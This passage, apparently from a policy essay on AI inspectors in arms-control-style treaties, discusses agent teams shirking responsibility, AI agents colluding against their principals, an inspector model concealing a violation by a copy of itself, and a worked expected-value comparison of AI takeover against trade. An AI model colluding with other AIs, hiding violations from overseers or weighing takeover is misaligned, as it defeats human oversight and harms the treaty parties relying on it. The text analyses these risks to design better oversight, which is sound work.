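Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Combining a written safety specification with a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the program worked best. The study covered only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the news task results less well.

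Similar agents may also make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. The warning made the agents crowd onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. An agreement that relied on one model for all its inspections could have the same problem.

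### Collusion

AI agents can also cooperate with each other against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the others. An AI inspector with a similar tendency might hide a violation by the model it was inspecting, especially if both were copies of the same model.

This undermines the usual reason for adding more inspectors. If three independent inspectors each have a 90% chance of noticing a violation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. If three copies of one model share the same blind spot, the chance that all three miss it could still be 10%. If the copies collude, they could conceal every violation.

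Preventing AI inspectors from communicating would make collusion harder but might not be enough to stop it. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market could learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. A treaty organisation could use models from different developers, have people recheck some of the models' work, and plant fake violations to see whether the inspectors report them. Planted violations would become less useful as models got better at recognising tests.

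### Who should have the final say

One option is to leave every important decision to people, in the spirit of the American and Chinese statements on human control. Voters and courts can hold officials responsible, and a misaligned model can do less harm if it has no power to act.

The main objection to requiring human approval is that people may be too slow. Kimpson's test suggests that power monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took five minutes to review, 92 people would have to be on duty at all times. A treaty organisation could manage that at one site, but monitoring all 20 million frontier chips would take about 185,000 people. Officials who had to approve so many decisions might also start accepting whatever an AI system recommended. And in a conflict, a country that waited for human approval could lose to one that didn't, so a rule requiring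 approval might need an international agreement.

People could instead delegate limited decisions that are easy to reverse. An AI inspector might be allowed to suspend a suspicious training run for an hour, but not to extend the suspension or punish the company. If it made a mistake, the company would lose an hour's work. But such powers tend to grow. After a year without serious mistakes, officials might extend the suspension to a week and dismiss the people who reviewed suspensions. The officials could still take the power back in principle, but there might be nobody left who knew how to do the job.

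*Habermolt* (2026) considers a larger kind of delegation, in which AI representatives would deliberate on people's behalf. AI mediators can process thousands of opinions, but people have limited time to read and reply. Representatives would remove that limit if they represented people accurately. But in the group bookings studied by Paliskara and colleagues, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person in more than half of the Claude runs. The exact figure is uncertain because Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, including those in its own runs, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. People using such representatives would still need a way to correct what they said.

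A more radical option is to give AI systems either a recognised stake in the outcome, such as property, or a say in decisions. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving them a stake. They think people and a capable AI with different goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which people want to switch it off and it wants to stop them. If the AI could own property, make contracts and sue for harm, both sides would gain from continuing to trade and would have less reason to attack.

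This works only while trade is worth more to the AI than attempting a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expects to gain 20 from future trade, while a successful takeover would be worth 100 and a failed one nothing. An attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 10, so trade is better, but at 30% the attempt is worth 30. Property could also raise the AI's chance of success, for instance by letting it buy more chips.

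In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that some future AI systems may have moral claims of their own if they can be harmed or can benefit, and that there could eventually be far more of them than people. They hope that a much richer world could leave both groups very well off. But nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI has interests, and a model's statements about itself are poor evidence because training shapes them. Giving AI systems voting rights would create another problem, because whoever owned the most chips could create the most voters by copying them.

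Governments could reverse most of these arrangements if they turned out badly, but they might be unable to take back property, votes or control of weapons from AI systems powerful enough to resist. The country that granted such powers would then have made a permanent choice for everyone else, including people not yet born. That is a reason to decide jointly whether to grant them, just as it is a reason to decide jointly whether to build superintelligence, even if the developer believes its AI is safe.

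Waiting could also do harm, because if AI systems do have interests, people may mistreat huge numbers of them in the meantime. Governments could start with protections that give an AI no power over people, such as a ban on training methods that appear to cause suffering. They could also agree that any AI system's authority would expire after a fixed period unless people renewed it, and that no country would grant permanent authority on its own.
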